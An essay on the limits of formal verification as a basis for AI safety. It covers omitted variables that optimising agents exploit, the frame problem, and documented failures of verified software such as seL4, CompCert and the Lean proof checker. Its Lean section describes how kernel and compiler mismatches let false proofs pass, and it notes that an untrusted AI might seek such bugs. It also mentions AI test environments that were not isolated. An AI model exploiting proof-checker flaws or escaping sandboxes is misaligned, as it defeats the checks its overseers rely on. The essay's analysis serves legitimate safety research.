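Modelling errors happen even when experts know that lives depend on the answer. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

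A safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State had a subtler gap. Physicists had put the risk that it would create a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion per year, partly because natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the stars. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only observe a planet that had survived, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence than it seems. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each of the argument's about 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance that the whole argument was flawed.

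They also use a statistical model of retractions, which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. This is a lower limit on the share of papers with serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

None of these cases involves a sample of world models for AI agents, so people would have to estimate a figure for the warehouse by going through the model's assumptions one by one. If there were a hundred independent assumptions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that at least one was false would be about 1%. That looks optimistic, because few assumptions in the first model of a busy warehouse would deserve so much confidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the *Challenger* disaster, points out that risk managers commonly have to work with imprecise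 and contested expert judgements because they have to decide anyway.

A second model built by a separate team reduces the doubt about whether the first omitted something important, if the two teams' omissions are independent. If both teams visited the site during a dry summer, for example, both could fail to account for a wet floor.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid acts like dropping a pencil, even though no argument is certain. Nobody knows how dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems equally risky. This defence doesn't work for an agent with plausible ways of doing harm. For such an agent, how much the 1% matters depends on the stakes. An owner might accept a 1% chance that a purchase moves a price too far, but a 1% chance of killing someone is much harder to accept. For the catastrophes that Dalrymple's plan aims to prevent, a limit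 of 1% is hardly a guarantee.

### What optimisation does to variables nobody mentioned

If the safety argument for a particle collider is flawed, the chance of harm may still be small, because nothing in a collider searches for the flaw. An optimising agent, however, compares many ways to raise its score, and some of the best may use up something that neither the score nor the bounds cover.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this for incomplete objectives. In their setting, a state of the world s is a list of attributes that people value, each with a lowest possible value. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources. C increases with every attribute, so once resources run out, one attribute can rise only if another falls. People's utility U also increases with every attribute, but the robot maximises a fixed objective that increases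 with some attributes and ignores the others.

Their first theorem is that if the state settles, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This is because if an ignored attribute were above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources on one that counts, so the state would not have settled.

Suppose a warehouse agent divides 100 staff hours a day between packing and upkeep (cleaning floors and servicing brakes). Each extra hour on either task is worth less than the one before, so let the value to the owner be the square root of the packing hours plus the square root of the upkeep hours. The agent's objective counts only packing.

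| Packing hours | Upkeep hours | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (start) | 64 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 64 | 36 | 14.0 |
| 100 (end) | 0 | 10.0 |

The agent does some good at first, which could reassure an owner who judged it by its early results. It then keeps moving hours away from upkeep until none are left.

The second theorem gives two conditions under which full optimisation leaves people arbitrarily badly off. First, for every level of utility u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must be compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Second, some ignored attribute must be able to fall low enough. When both conditions hold, the agent ends at utility u or below, whatever optimisation method it uses. The example shows why it matters how low the attribute can fall. If the law required 36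 hours of upkeep, the agent would have to stop at the third row, and the owner would be no worse off than at the start.

The theorems concern attributes missing from an *objective*, but a containment guarantee can also fail because a variable is missing from the *world model*. The two problems are connected because a specification can only refer to what the model contains. Suppose the model includes the benefit of packing hours but assumes that robots always brake at 2 metres per second squared. Upkeep hours then appear wasted, so an agent that plans with this model will cut them. As the brakes wear, braking falls to 1 metre per second squared. A robot meeting a walking person now has to react 6.9 metres away to keep its one-metre distance, but it still reacts at the certified 4.3 metres and hits the person before it stops. This happens even though the agent never aimed at the person and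 the certificate is still valid for the model.

An agent will exploit an omission only if it can affect the missing variable and gain by doing so. It has no reason to change the colour of the shelves, for example, because their colour doesn't compete with its objective. The theorems also assume that the agent optimises to completion, whereas a weaker agent might stop while it was still doing good. The most dangerous models of the world are probably those that include an action's benefits but leave out its harms.

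An objective can also go wrong by rewarding a step on the way to a goal. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an objective gives a large reward for the final goal and a small one for an intermediate goal. The policy with the highest average reward stays at the intermediate goal, because after reaching the final goal the agent must wait a long time before it can earn more reward. A warehouse agent with a small bonus for full shelves might keep them full and ship little.

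Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. In the first, the robot holds every unmentioned attribute constant, so any gain on its objective is a real gain. They admit this is hard when the set of unmentioned attributes is large and unknown. In the second, people revise the objective often. In the example, an hour of packing is worth more than an hour of upkeep until the split reaches 50–50, and less after that, so an owner who reviews the roster can change the objective at that point. Frequent revision is guaranteed to help only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the reviews. The owner must also be able to see upkeep falling and know that it matters.

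### Why nobody can list the omissions in advance

The obvious remedy, adding upkeep and everything else that matters to the model, is hard to carry out, as researchers found early on when they tried to describe everyday actions in logic. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove that a person could start a conversation by looking up a telephone number and dialling it. They failed because nothing in their axioms implied that the person still had a telephone after looking up the number. With n actions and m facts that can change, they might have needed m × n statements about what stays the same. A warehouse with 200 kinds of action and 5,000 changeable facts could need a million such statements.

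The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* defines the frame problem as the challenge of representing an action's effects in logic without having to represent a large number of obvious non-effects. One solution is to assume that an action changes only what its description mentions. This makes modelling practical, but if the description omits an effect, the model will wrongly imply that it doesn't happen. Another overview, *Frame Problem*, says such solutions assume, for example, that one knows all the possible causes of a given kind of effect.

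The *ramification problem* concerns indirect effects. Suppose the agent turns down the heating at night to save money, and the model includes only the smaller energy bill. When the doors open in the morning, damp air meets the cold concrete and water condenses on the floor, which halves the robots' braking. One person might know about the heating schedule and another about the braking tests, without either connecting the two.

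The *qualification problem* is that however many conditions one lists for an action to succeed, someone can always think of another. McCarthy's *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. A robot's brakes similarly depend on sound pads, a dry floor and wheels free of tangled plastic wrap.

McCarthy illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle, *Missionaries and Cannibals*, in which six people must cross a river in a boat that holds two. A listener proposes using a bridge, since the puzzle does not rule one out, and then a helicopter. When told the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy's answer is circumscription, a formal rule for assuming that the only obstacles are those the known facts imply. *Applications of Circumscription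 to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1984) later applied the same idea to the frame problem, using the rule to minimise how much of a situation counts as abnormal.

Such a rule can help an agent get across a river, but it is the wrong default for a safety proof because it assumes the brakes work unless there is a reason to think otherwise. McCarthy accepted it as a rule of inference only in puzzles, and called it a "rule of conjecture" in real life. He also doubted that probabilities would solve the problem, since people usually leave sea monsters off the list of possibilities they assign probabilities to. Interval models have the same limitation because their adversary can choose only among next states the modeller has listed.

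Databases often rely on a similar default. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) defined the closed-world assumption, under which a system treats whatever it cannot prove as false. If an airline's database has no flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, the system concludes that there is none. Reiter thought the assumption reasonable for most applications, but stressed that it "presumes total knowledge about the domain". The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* contrasts it with the open-world assumption, under which missing information supports no conclusion. A sound model has to treat missing records as the open-world assumption does. If nobody has recorded whether a forklift is in aisle seven, the model must allow for one being there.

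These problems show that no formal procedure can certify a list of relevant variables as complete, even if the list is complete. Good engineers may well think of everything that affects a particular brake, but the owner would have no proof that they had, so the model would still be in doubt.

### Modelling only what leads to the harm

Defenders of verification can reply that a bound needs only the variables that lead to the stated harm, so a proof about how far a robot rolls can leave out its suppliers' moods. A modeller can also often cover causes that nobody has thought of by bounding the quantity they affect. For example, condensation, worn pads and spilled oil all reduce braking. If the model allows any braking rate of at least 0.5 metres per second squared, the proof covers these and any other causes, as long as braking stays within that range.

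Assuming a worst-case braking rate is the best answer to the problem of listing omissions, but it means robots must react to people from farther away. At a braking rate of 0.5, a robot has to react when the person is 12.1 metres away, nearly three times the original distance, so robots in a crowded warehouse would spend much of the day standing still. Somebody must also justify the figure of 0.5, but testing the brakes on the worst floor they can produce is far easier than listing everything that could make a floor slippery.

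The method works less well where no such quantity has a known limit. A purchase raises the price by λ per unit bought, but the owner cannot test λ on the worst possible market. A narrow bound can also miss what people care about. The one-metre rule covers only moving robots, so a pallet that falls from a badly stacked shelf can kill someone without breaking the rule.

### Rejecting whatever the model cannot rule out

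Another reply is that a cautious system can refuse any action whose effects it cannot rule out, but this might be expensive. In a discussion under Kolly and Segerie's 2023 explanation of Dalrymple's plan, one reader asked about a very modest guarantee, that a screen reliably shows which program is running on a computer. An agent could defeat it with a zero-day, a software flaw still unknown to the people who could fix it. The reader asked whether the world model would have to contain every such flaw, or whether someone would first have to verify all the software and hardware. If verified computers cost much more than ordinary ones, that would count against Dalrymple's estimate that the project would be cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider.

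Another reader replied that the model would not need to specify the flaws. During training, the system could reject and penalise any action unless the model gave high confidence that the action would not exploit a flaw. The agent would then learn to prefer simple actions that are easy to verify. This reader granted that the rule would conflict with wanting useful work from the agent, and said that how much one could ask of it was a wide-open question.

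The questioner considered this some progress, because showing that one action is very unlikely to exploit a flaw seems easier than showing that a computer has no flaws. But the questioner guessed that no foreseeable method could show this with few enough false alarms, and would have been surprised to see even the screen guarantee achieved for an agent that did useful work.

In the warehouse, the rule would affect ordinary correspondence first. An attachment might exploit a flaw in the supplier's mail program, which the owner can't inspect. Even a verified mail program could have such a flaw, since verified software has had bugs too. Suppose the owner wants a total risk of at most one in a million per shift, and the agent takes 480 actions per shift. Each action may then carry a risk of about two in a billion. To establish this from experience alone, the owner would need about 1.4 billion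 similar actions without harm, or about 8,000 years of daily shifts. The agent would probably have to give up attachments and free-form negotiation and send only short plain-text messages from fixed templates. It could still reorder standard stock, but a conventional ordering program can do that too.

Refusing to act isn't always harmless either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* describes doing nothing as sometimes "simply one option amongst others". If the agent running a medicine warehouse stopped reordering stock or left the chillers off, the medicines would run out or spoil. A policy of rejecting actions therefore needs a default action that is itself safe.

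More seriously, the rule catches only the effects that the model marks as uncertain. Turning down the heating would pass because the model gives it a definite, harmless effect. To catch it, the modellers would have to reverse the usual default and assume that every action can affect every variable until someone justifies an exception. That would be sound, but they would again need the frame problem's million statements, this time with evidence for each one. They could save work by treating variables in groups, for example by showing that no e-mail can reach the robots' brakes because the two systems share no connection. Such physical separation makes exceptions easier to justify, but a thermostat in the same building as the robots is not separated from them in this way.

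### Writing the assumptions down

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every safety method rests on assumptions, and that they write theirs down. This answers the worry about false statements better than the worry about omissions. An auditor can challenge a line that puts the minimum braking rate at 2, but will find no line about the heating to challenge unless the modellers have written out their exceptions.

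Testing has an advantage here because a robot that drives across the real floor on a cold morning encounters the condensation even if nobody thought of it. But tests sample the omitted variables only at the values they have that day, and an optimising agent may later change those values. If the brakes are tested while the staff spend 64 hours a day on upkeep, the owner learns little about how they would perform without servicing.

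An explicit model makes it easier to learn from surprises. If a robot takes longer to stop than the model allows, the owner knows before anyone gets hurt that the model is unsound, and which figure to question first. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar check for risk estimates, which is to compare what the model implies about smaller, more common accidents with how often they happen. They also suggest having one team make the estimate and another challenge it. For the warehouse, the second team's most useful task would be to look for actions whose benefits are in the model but whose harms are left out, since an optimising agent is most likely to exploit those omissions.

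## Where formally verified systems have failed in use

People who verify software have had to state their assumptions for decades, and others have looked for false ones. A proof's trusted computing base is everything it assumes to be correct. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides this base into formal models of parts of the system (such as the processor), parts with no formal model (such as the operating system), and the tools that check the proofs. Researchers have found faults in all three, and far fewer in the code that the proofs cover.

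### The seL4 kernel

A kernel, the core of an operating system, controls memory and decides which program may use what. Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished the first proof of the seL4 kernel in 2009, after about 20 person-years of work. They showed that its some 8,700 lines of C do only what an abstract specification allows, which rules out failures such as crashes and buffer overflows. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 stops one program from altering or reading another's data without permission.

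The first proof assumed that the C compiler, the boot code, and a few hundred lines of hand-written assembly were correct, and that the hardware behaved as specified. Researchers later removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors by proving that the compiled program matches the C code.

In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in many common processors that let a program use the timing of certain operations to infer data it isn't allowed to read. The seL4 secrecy theorem was still true because it explicitly excluded timing leaks. But if the warehouse agent shared such a processor with the company's payroll program, the theorem would not guarantee that the agent couldn't learn people's salaries.

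### CompCert under random testing

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the source code requires, provided the program avoids operations that the C standard leaves undefined. A compiler's correctness matters to everyone who verifies C programs, because a faulty compiler can undermine even a kernel like seL4, as *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) pointed out.

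Researchers tested eleven compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with exactly one correct result. Such programs are hard to generate because they must avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour listed in the C standard. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and suspected a bug in any compiler whose output differed from the majority. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, silently produced wrong code at some point.

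Six of the wrong-code bugs in CompCert were in its unverified front end. Two more problems came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. The model put no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits, so CompCert sometimes produced instructions that had no valid encoding. The modellers had relied on the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject such numbers, and it did.

CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time to test the early 2011 version and found no case where it produced wrong code. The proof covers CompCert's middle stage, which rearranges a program to make it run faster. They found no bugs in that stage, though they had found some there in every other compiler they tested.

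Testing of this kind can't prove that a compiler has no bugs, and the programs Csmith generated in 2011 left out floating-point arithmetic and recursion, among other features. The difference between CompCert and other compilers also shrank. John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran two million new programs through newer versions of CompCert and found no bugs, but GCC failed only once in the same runs. By then GCC's developers had fixed most of the bugs Csmith had found.

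Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, reviewed CompCert's known faults and found none in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which expands and prints assembly instructions, and where nobody had systematically tested every case. They found no bugs from the axioms in the proof or from the tool that turns it into a runnable program, although specialists had worried more about these.

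One of their examples, from a version of CompCert for a processor called the KVX, shows how proofs can succeed even when the model is unsound. The KVX has an instruction for reading memory that returns zero if the address is invalid, instead of stopping the program. The modellers copied this rule from the manual. But the processor checks addresses one page of memory at a time, whereas CompCert keeps track of much smaller blocks. A read just past the end of a block is invalid in CompCert, yet the processor may accept it and return whatever is stored there. In the model, such a read always returned zero, and all the proofs succeeded. The developers made the model sound, though less precise, by allowing the read to return any value.

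CompCert is now part of TELEPERM XS, a platform for safety control systems in nuclear plants. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) acknowledges that the proof is only as reliable as its trusted computing base, and reports that the platform's core does not use CompCert's unproven extensions.

### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps data on several computers, which have to stay consistent even when one crashes or a message is lost. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three that had machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code. The researchers read the code and specifications, and tested the systems against duplicated and reordered messages, half-finished disk writes and false error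 reports.

The researchers found 16 bugs. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols, the verified rules the computers use to coordinate, and found none there.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, disk and clients | 11 | A server applies the same update twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool can pass an incorrect program |
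| Specification | 2 | A check can never fail |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. Some came from an unsound model of the network. Chapar's algorithm assumes that every message arrives exactly once, but its servers sent messages by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicate of an old message could overwrite newer data, and one lost message could keep a server from showing later updates. In the terms used earlier, R contained runs with duplicated messages that were missing from B(M).

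The same thing could happen in the warehouse. Suppose a verified program sends one order for 500 units, the most the cap allows, and an unverified mail gateway delivers it twice. The supplier then ships 1,000 units, even though the verified program behaved as proved. On the earlier figures, that moves the price by 2%.

Verified code can fail when it runs out of a resource that its proof assumes is unlimited. If one Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function generated from verified code used up the leading server's stack memory, which the proof did not cover, and crashed that server.

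Fonseca and colleagues showed that one guarantee in IronFleet's specification was weaker than users would expect. After they changed seven lines to disable the feature that stops a request from being carried out twice, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known of the gap and did not understand the promised property to include this protection. The specification problem in Chapar was a test program that checked a condition it had already established, so the check always succeeded.

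Fonseca and colleagues warn against generalising from three research prototypes. Each had at least one fault outside the proof, but the sample is too small and unusual to estimate the probability of an unsound model, on which the limit on an owner's total risk depends. The location of the faults is more informative. They were in the specifications, the connecting code and the auxiliary tools, which were typically a few hundred lines long. The researchers found none in the much larger operating systems and verifiers that the proofs also relied on, but they searched those less closely and may have missed bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs in its connecting code. A set of tests aimed only at the parts that the proofs relied on, and mostly at these interfaces, detects 13 of the 16 bugs. For a warehouse owner with a limited budget, the mail gateway and the robots'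 motor controllers would be good places to start testing.

### Faults found in 2026

Lean is a programming language that also lets people write proofs and check them by machine. Ten AI agents used it to write lean-zip, a compression library, and to prove that compressing and then decompressing any data below one gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes another AI agent's attack on the library. The tester first removed the theorems and documentation, because an agent that knew the code was verified might give up early.

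After about 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory faults in the verified code. It found a way to crash the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. It also found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. Lean's developers released a fix in April (Lean, 2026). The tests were designed mainly to find crashes and memory faults, so they are weaker evidence that the library's outputs are always correct.

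In July, Lean's developers fixed two faults in the kernel, the small program that checks proofs. Either fault would have let a deliberately deceptive program get a false theorem accepted. The developers said that the first was a risk only where an attacker already had easier ways to cheat, and that the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs still worked. The second, which they announced six days later, could defeat that procedure too. An independently written checker did not share the second fault, but it had a different one, and a single false proof could exploit both. That checker's developers had fixed its fault shortly before.

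These faults matter more for AI safety than for ordinary programming. Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that someone would run into a proof-checker bug by accident and not notice that something was wrong. An untrusted AI that writes its own proofs might look for such a bug. The defence is to use several independent checkers and keep them up to date, but in the July case independent checkers were wrong about the same proof.

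Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault outside Lean's kernel. Lean has a mathematical definition of each function and also runs a compiled version, and for one text function the two could give different results. A proof that relied on both could derive a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. The security firm used this to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Users who check what such a proof depends on can see that it trusts the compiler as well as the kernel. The developers removed the mismatch within five days of the report. The mathematical definition is a model of the compiled code, and where the two differ, even a proof about a program's own behaviour can be wrong about what the program does.

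Verified cryptographic code has a longer record of everyday use. Karthikeyan Bhargavan helped build HACL\*, a library whose code is in Firefox and Linux. It comes from 245,000 lines of verified source, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C that adapt it to particular machines. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) says that in nine years the project twice found errors in its specifications, while users more often found bugs in the unverified C. He adds that, as of February 2026, nobody had found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, a newer library from his company, Cryspen.

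Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, gives a less favourable account of libcrux, listing 13 vulnerabilities in it and a related library. Nine are in unverified code, and one of those caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four are in verified specifications and proofs, and include a wrong constant, a missing step and a false proof. His firm, Symbolic Software, also published *The Verification Facade* (2026), a critique of Cryspen's verification tools that counts 16 vulnerabilities across six projects.

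Neither man is neutral, since Bhargavan's company sells its expertise in verified code and Kobeissi's has published a series of attacks on it. Their accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Kobeissi was still revising his paper in June and code can be correct even when its specification contains an error. They agree that most of the faults were in unverified code. Kobeissi's four are more worrying for anyone who hopes to verify an AI agent, because a proof checker cannot detect that people have given it the wrong thing to prove.

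### Aircraft and spacecraft

The proofs discussed so far are about software. Researchers have rarely proved anything about moving physical objects, but they have done so for ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. Its designers model encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process and use the model to compute a large table of scores, which the system uses to choose its advice.

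In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues wrote a separate model of two aircraft in continuous motion. For each kind of advice, they proved which relative positions and speeds make it safe, meaning that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. They then compared these results with the advice in a version of the real system, whose design had not been verified, and found weaknesses where that advice conflicted with their theorem.

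The theorem assumes that the other aircraft keeps flying in a straight line and that the pilot follows the advice with at least a minimum vertical acceleration. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude and the system tells one to climb at 25 feet per second. If the pilot accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared, the aircraft gains the 100 feet of separation it needs in about 5.6 seconds. If the pilot takes five seconds to react, the total is about 10.6 seconds. A model can include such a delay, but the proof doesn't cover a pilot who ignores the advice.

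In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. An older collision-avoidance system had told one crew to climb, but they followed an air-traffic controller's instruction to descend. The other crew, whose system told them to descend, obeyed it. The older system had not been formally verified, but a proof that assumed pilots would obey the system would not have prevented the crash.

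Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, uses the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars to show how little of a mission formal proofs may cover. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to check that the onboard software would not fail because of flaws in its design. They did not prove that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the software from running. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, and notes that about half of Mars missions have failed. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%.

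The calculation is rough because many of the historical missions used much older technology. The rover landed safely, but the example shows why a proof about a component should not be treated as a proof about the whole system. Dickson adds that no complex AI system in the physical world has a formal guarantee as strong as supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope for. The work on ACAS X comes closer than the Mars software, but only for encounters that satisfy its assumptions about the pilots and the flight paths.

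### The argument over whether programs can be verified

Computer scientists were arguing about these limits long before CompCert or seL4 existed. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, looked for mistakes, simplified it and used the result elsewhere. They argued that proofs about programs would deserve little confidence because they are too long and dull for anyone to do this work.

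Machine checking has answered much of this argument. A checker checks every line, and the results for CompCert suggest that this works. A post on Lipton's own blog, *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), repeated the finding that six years of processor time had turned up no wrong code in CompCert. The argument still applies to specifications, which no checker can compare with what people want. Someone found the bug in Chapar's test program by reading the program, and the disagreement about IronFleet's guarantee was a small example of the social process that the three authors described.

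The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *Limits of Correctness in Computers* (1985) that a computer acts on the world through a model of it, and that no proof about the program shows how well that model fits. His example was an American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a Soviet missile attack in 1960 when its radar had picked up the rising Moon. Nobody had allowed for the Moon, so a proof that the station met its specification would not have prevented the alarm.

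In 2026, several AI laboratories found that test environments they had assumed were isolated from the outside world were not. These environments had not been formally verified, but a proof that assumed isolation would have been equally wrong about what the AI systems could reach.

James Fetzer went further than Smith in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished an abstract program, which people can prove theorems about, from the physical machine that runs it. Only observation can show how the machine behaves, so no proof can guarantee its behaviour. This is logically correct, and seL4's proofs accordingly assume that the hardware behaves as specified. The proofs can still be useful, because engineers can test a processor against its manual and then rely on the result for every program that runs on it, but they have no comparable manual for a supplier or a market.

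Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, thinks the 1979 paper set computer science back by decades. He argues that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI systems will find and exploit every weakness it has, though he does not claim that proofs make security easy. He also argues that a proof removes the need to trust the expert who designed a system, since anyone can check the proof.

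The evidence supports him on software. Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs in the records of mature, unverified distributed systems, but no protocol bugs in the three verified ones. Yang and colleagues likewise found many bugs in the middle stages of ordinary compilers and none in CompCert's. But in these cases people already had a fairly exact idea of what the program should do, and could write much of it down. They also had to trust whoever chose the proof's assumptions, as people still do.

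Omohundro's point about powerful attackers also applies to those assumptions. AI models helped find at least three of the 2026 Lean faults: the runtime overflow, the text function mismatch and the first of the two kernel bugs. Attackers can use the same models, and verification gives them a reason to focus on whatever the proof assumes.

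## How far physical and biological systems can be modelled

Viruses and human bodies don't come with a specification, as processors do. Andrew Dickson argues that most serious AI threats involve systems too complex to model precisely. He describes three obstacles: chemistry and biology lack complete rules, detailed models need too much computing, and nobody can measure a system's starting state exactly. But some safety bounds may still be provable, because proving a bound requires less than predicting exactly what a system will do.

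### Missing laws

Physicists know the equations that govern atoms and electrons in ordinary matter, but they can solve them accurately only for very small systems. Larger systems require approximations, often with unknown errors. In a comment on Kolly and Segerie's 2023 explanation of Dalrymple's plan, a reader with years of experience in quantum chemistry simulation disputed the idea that a world model would "only" have to cover quantum chemistry and the levels above it. According to this reader, chemists can't reliably predict from quantum mechanics whether a material will be a superconductor. Even estimating how quantum effects change the motion of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre across can take hundreds of processor cores several days.

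The chemist worried most about checking an AI's inventions. If an AI designed a molecular machine that relied on weak forces between molecules, which the usual approximations handle badly, people couldn't verify the design without better simulations than they have. The chemist didn't think this made the whole plan unworkable, since the AI could write recipes and state what each should produce, and people could try them in sealed laboratories. The chemist added that if better simulation proved impossible, no AI should be able to invent anything too strange for people to check. That doesn't follow, because people found superconductors by experiment decades before anyone could explain them, and an AI with a laboratory could make similar discoveries.

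Another reader expected an advanced AI to build a specialised predictor for quantum chemistry, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Such a predictor could be very useful for planning, but a proof would also need a limit on its error, including for molecules unlike any in its training data. Good results on familiar molecules don't establish such a limit.

Biologists do not know what some parts of living cells do. The J. Craig Venter Institute built a "minimal cell", a bacterium with so few genes that researchers could hope to understand all of them. In 2016, 149 of its genes had no known function, and in the current version 92 of 493 still have none. *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer model of the cell. The model includes some chemical reactions for which nobody had identified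 a gene, and assumes that uncharacterised proteins carry them out. This assumption is a sensible way to make predictions, but a sound model would also have to allow for anything else those proteins might do.

### The cost of computing

Dickson cites the 2022 model to show the limits of computing, describing it as a simulation of 20 minutes in the life of one cell of two billion atoms. The cell does contain about that many atoms, but the model doesn't track each one. It places whole proteins and other large molecules on a three-dimensional grid and covers more than 7,000 reactions. Simulating 20 minutes took 8 to 10 hours on a graphics processor, so the researchers did it for only eight cells. Zane Thornburg told NVIDIA that simulating every atom would take years.

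In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, the same group (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) simulated the cell's whole life cycle in three dimensions, including growth, DNA copying and division. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, the 105-minute cycle took six days to compute, and simulated cells finished within two minutes of real ones on average. The researchers had repeatedly adjusted the model to fit experiments, so this accuracy doesn't show how well it would predict an unfamiliar cell. The model also averages over the motion of atoms. Simulations that track individual atoms can include hundreds of millions of them, according to *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, but cover only short parts of a cell's life. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular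 models with Bentopy* describes a molecular model of the minimal cell at half its real diameter, and so about an eighth of its volume, to keep the computing manageable.

Verification is harder than simulation because each run follows only one possible history. In 2022 Thornburg and colleagues simulated 207 cells with a model that saves computation by ignoring where molecules are. In 33 of them a key molecule ran out, and the cell could no longer break down sugar. A safety bound depends on cells like those 33, so predicting the average cell well is not enough. If the failure had affected one cell in 10,000, 207 runs would have had only a 2% chance of showing it.

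### Unmeasured starting conditions

A simulation also requires data on what the cell contains at the start. In 2022 nobody had measured the absolute amounts of the minimal cell's small molecules, so the researchers estimated them mainly by scaling figures from *E. coli*, a much larger bacterium.

Dickson illustrates this obstacle with the brain. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* describes a 2024 map of a piece of human brain half the size of a grain of rice. The map covers about a millionth of a brain and takes up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Google Research next set out to map a region of the mouse brain that handles memory, which should require about 25 petabytes. Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* estimates that a map of a whole human brain would require hundreds of exabytes, or hundreds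 of thousands of petabytes.

Researchers have mapped the entire brain of an adult fruit fly, as the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports. Zimmer (2025) wrote in the *New York Times* that mapping a whole mouse brain would take decades or centuries with current methods. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and that paying people to correct the computer's tracing of its 70 million neurons would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. Costs are falling quickly, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a total of about $1 per neuron by 2030. Even at that price, a human brain with 100 billion neurons would cost $100 billion to map.

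Such a map would still not provide a starting state for a model of a living person, because it shows which cells connect in a piece of dead tissue but not which cells are active at a given moment. Recordings of activity approach whole-brain coverage only in worms and fruit flies. According to the 2025 summary, the main barrier to better models is experimental data, not hardware or algorithms.

Ammann replies that a sound model can start from a range of values instead of an exact state. Whether the resulting bound is useful depends on how fast that range widens over time.

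### Chaos and the bounds that survive it

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially until they are as large as the system allows. Suppose that an error doubles every period. An initial error e then reaches a tolerance L after

$$k = \log_2 \frac{L}{e}$$

periods. Measuring the start a thousand times better divides e by 1,000, which adds log₂ 1,000 periods, or about ten, however long the forecast was before.

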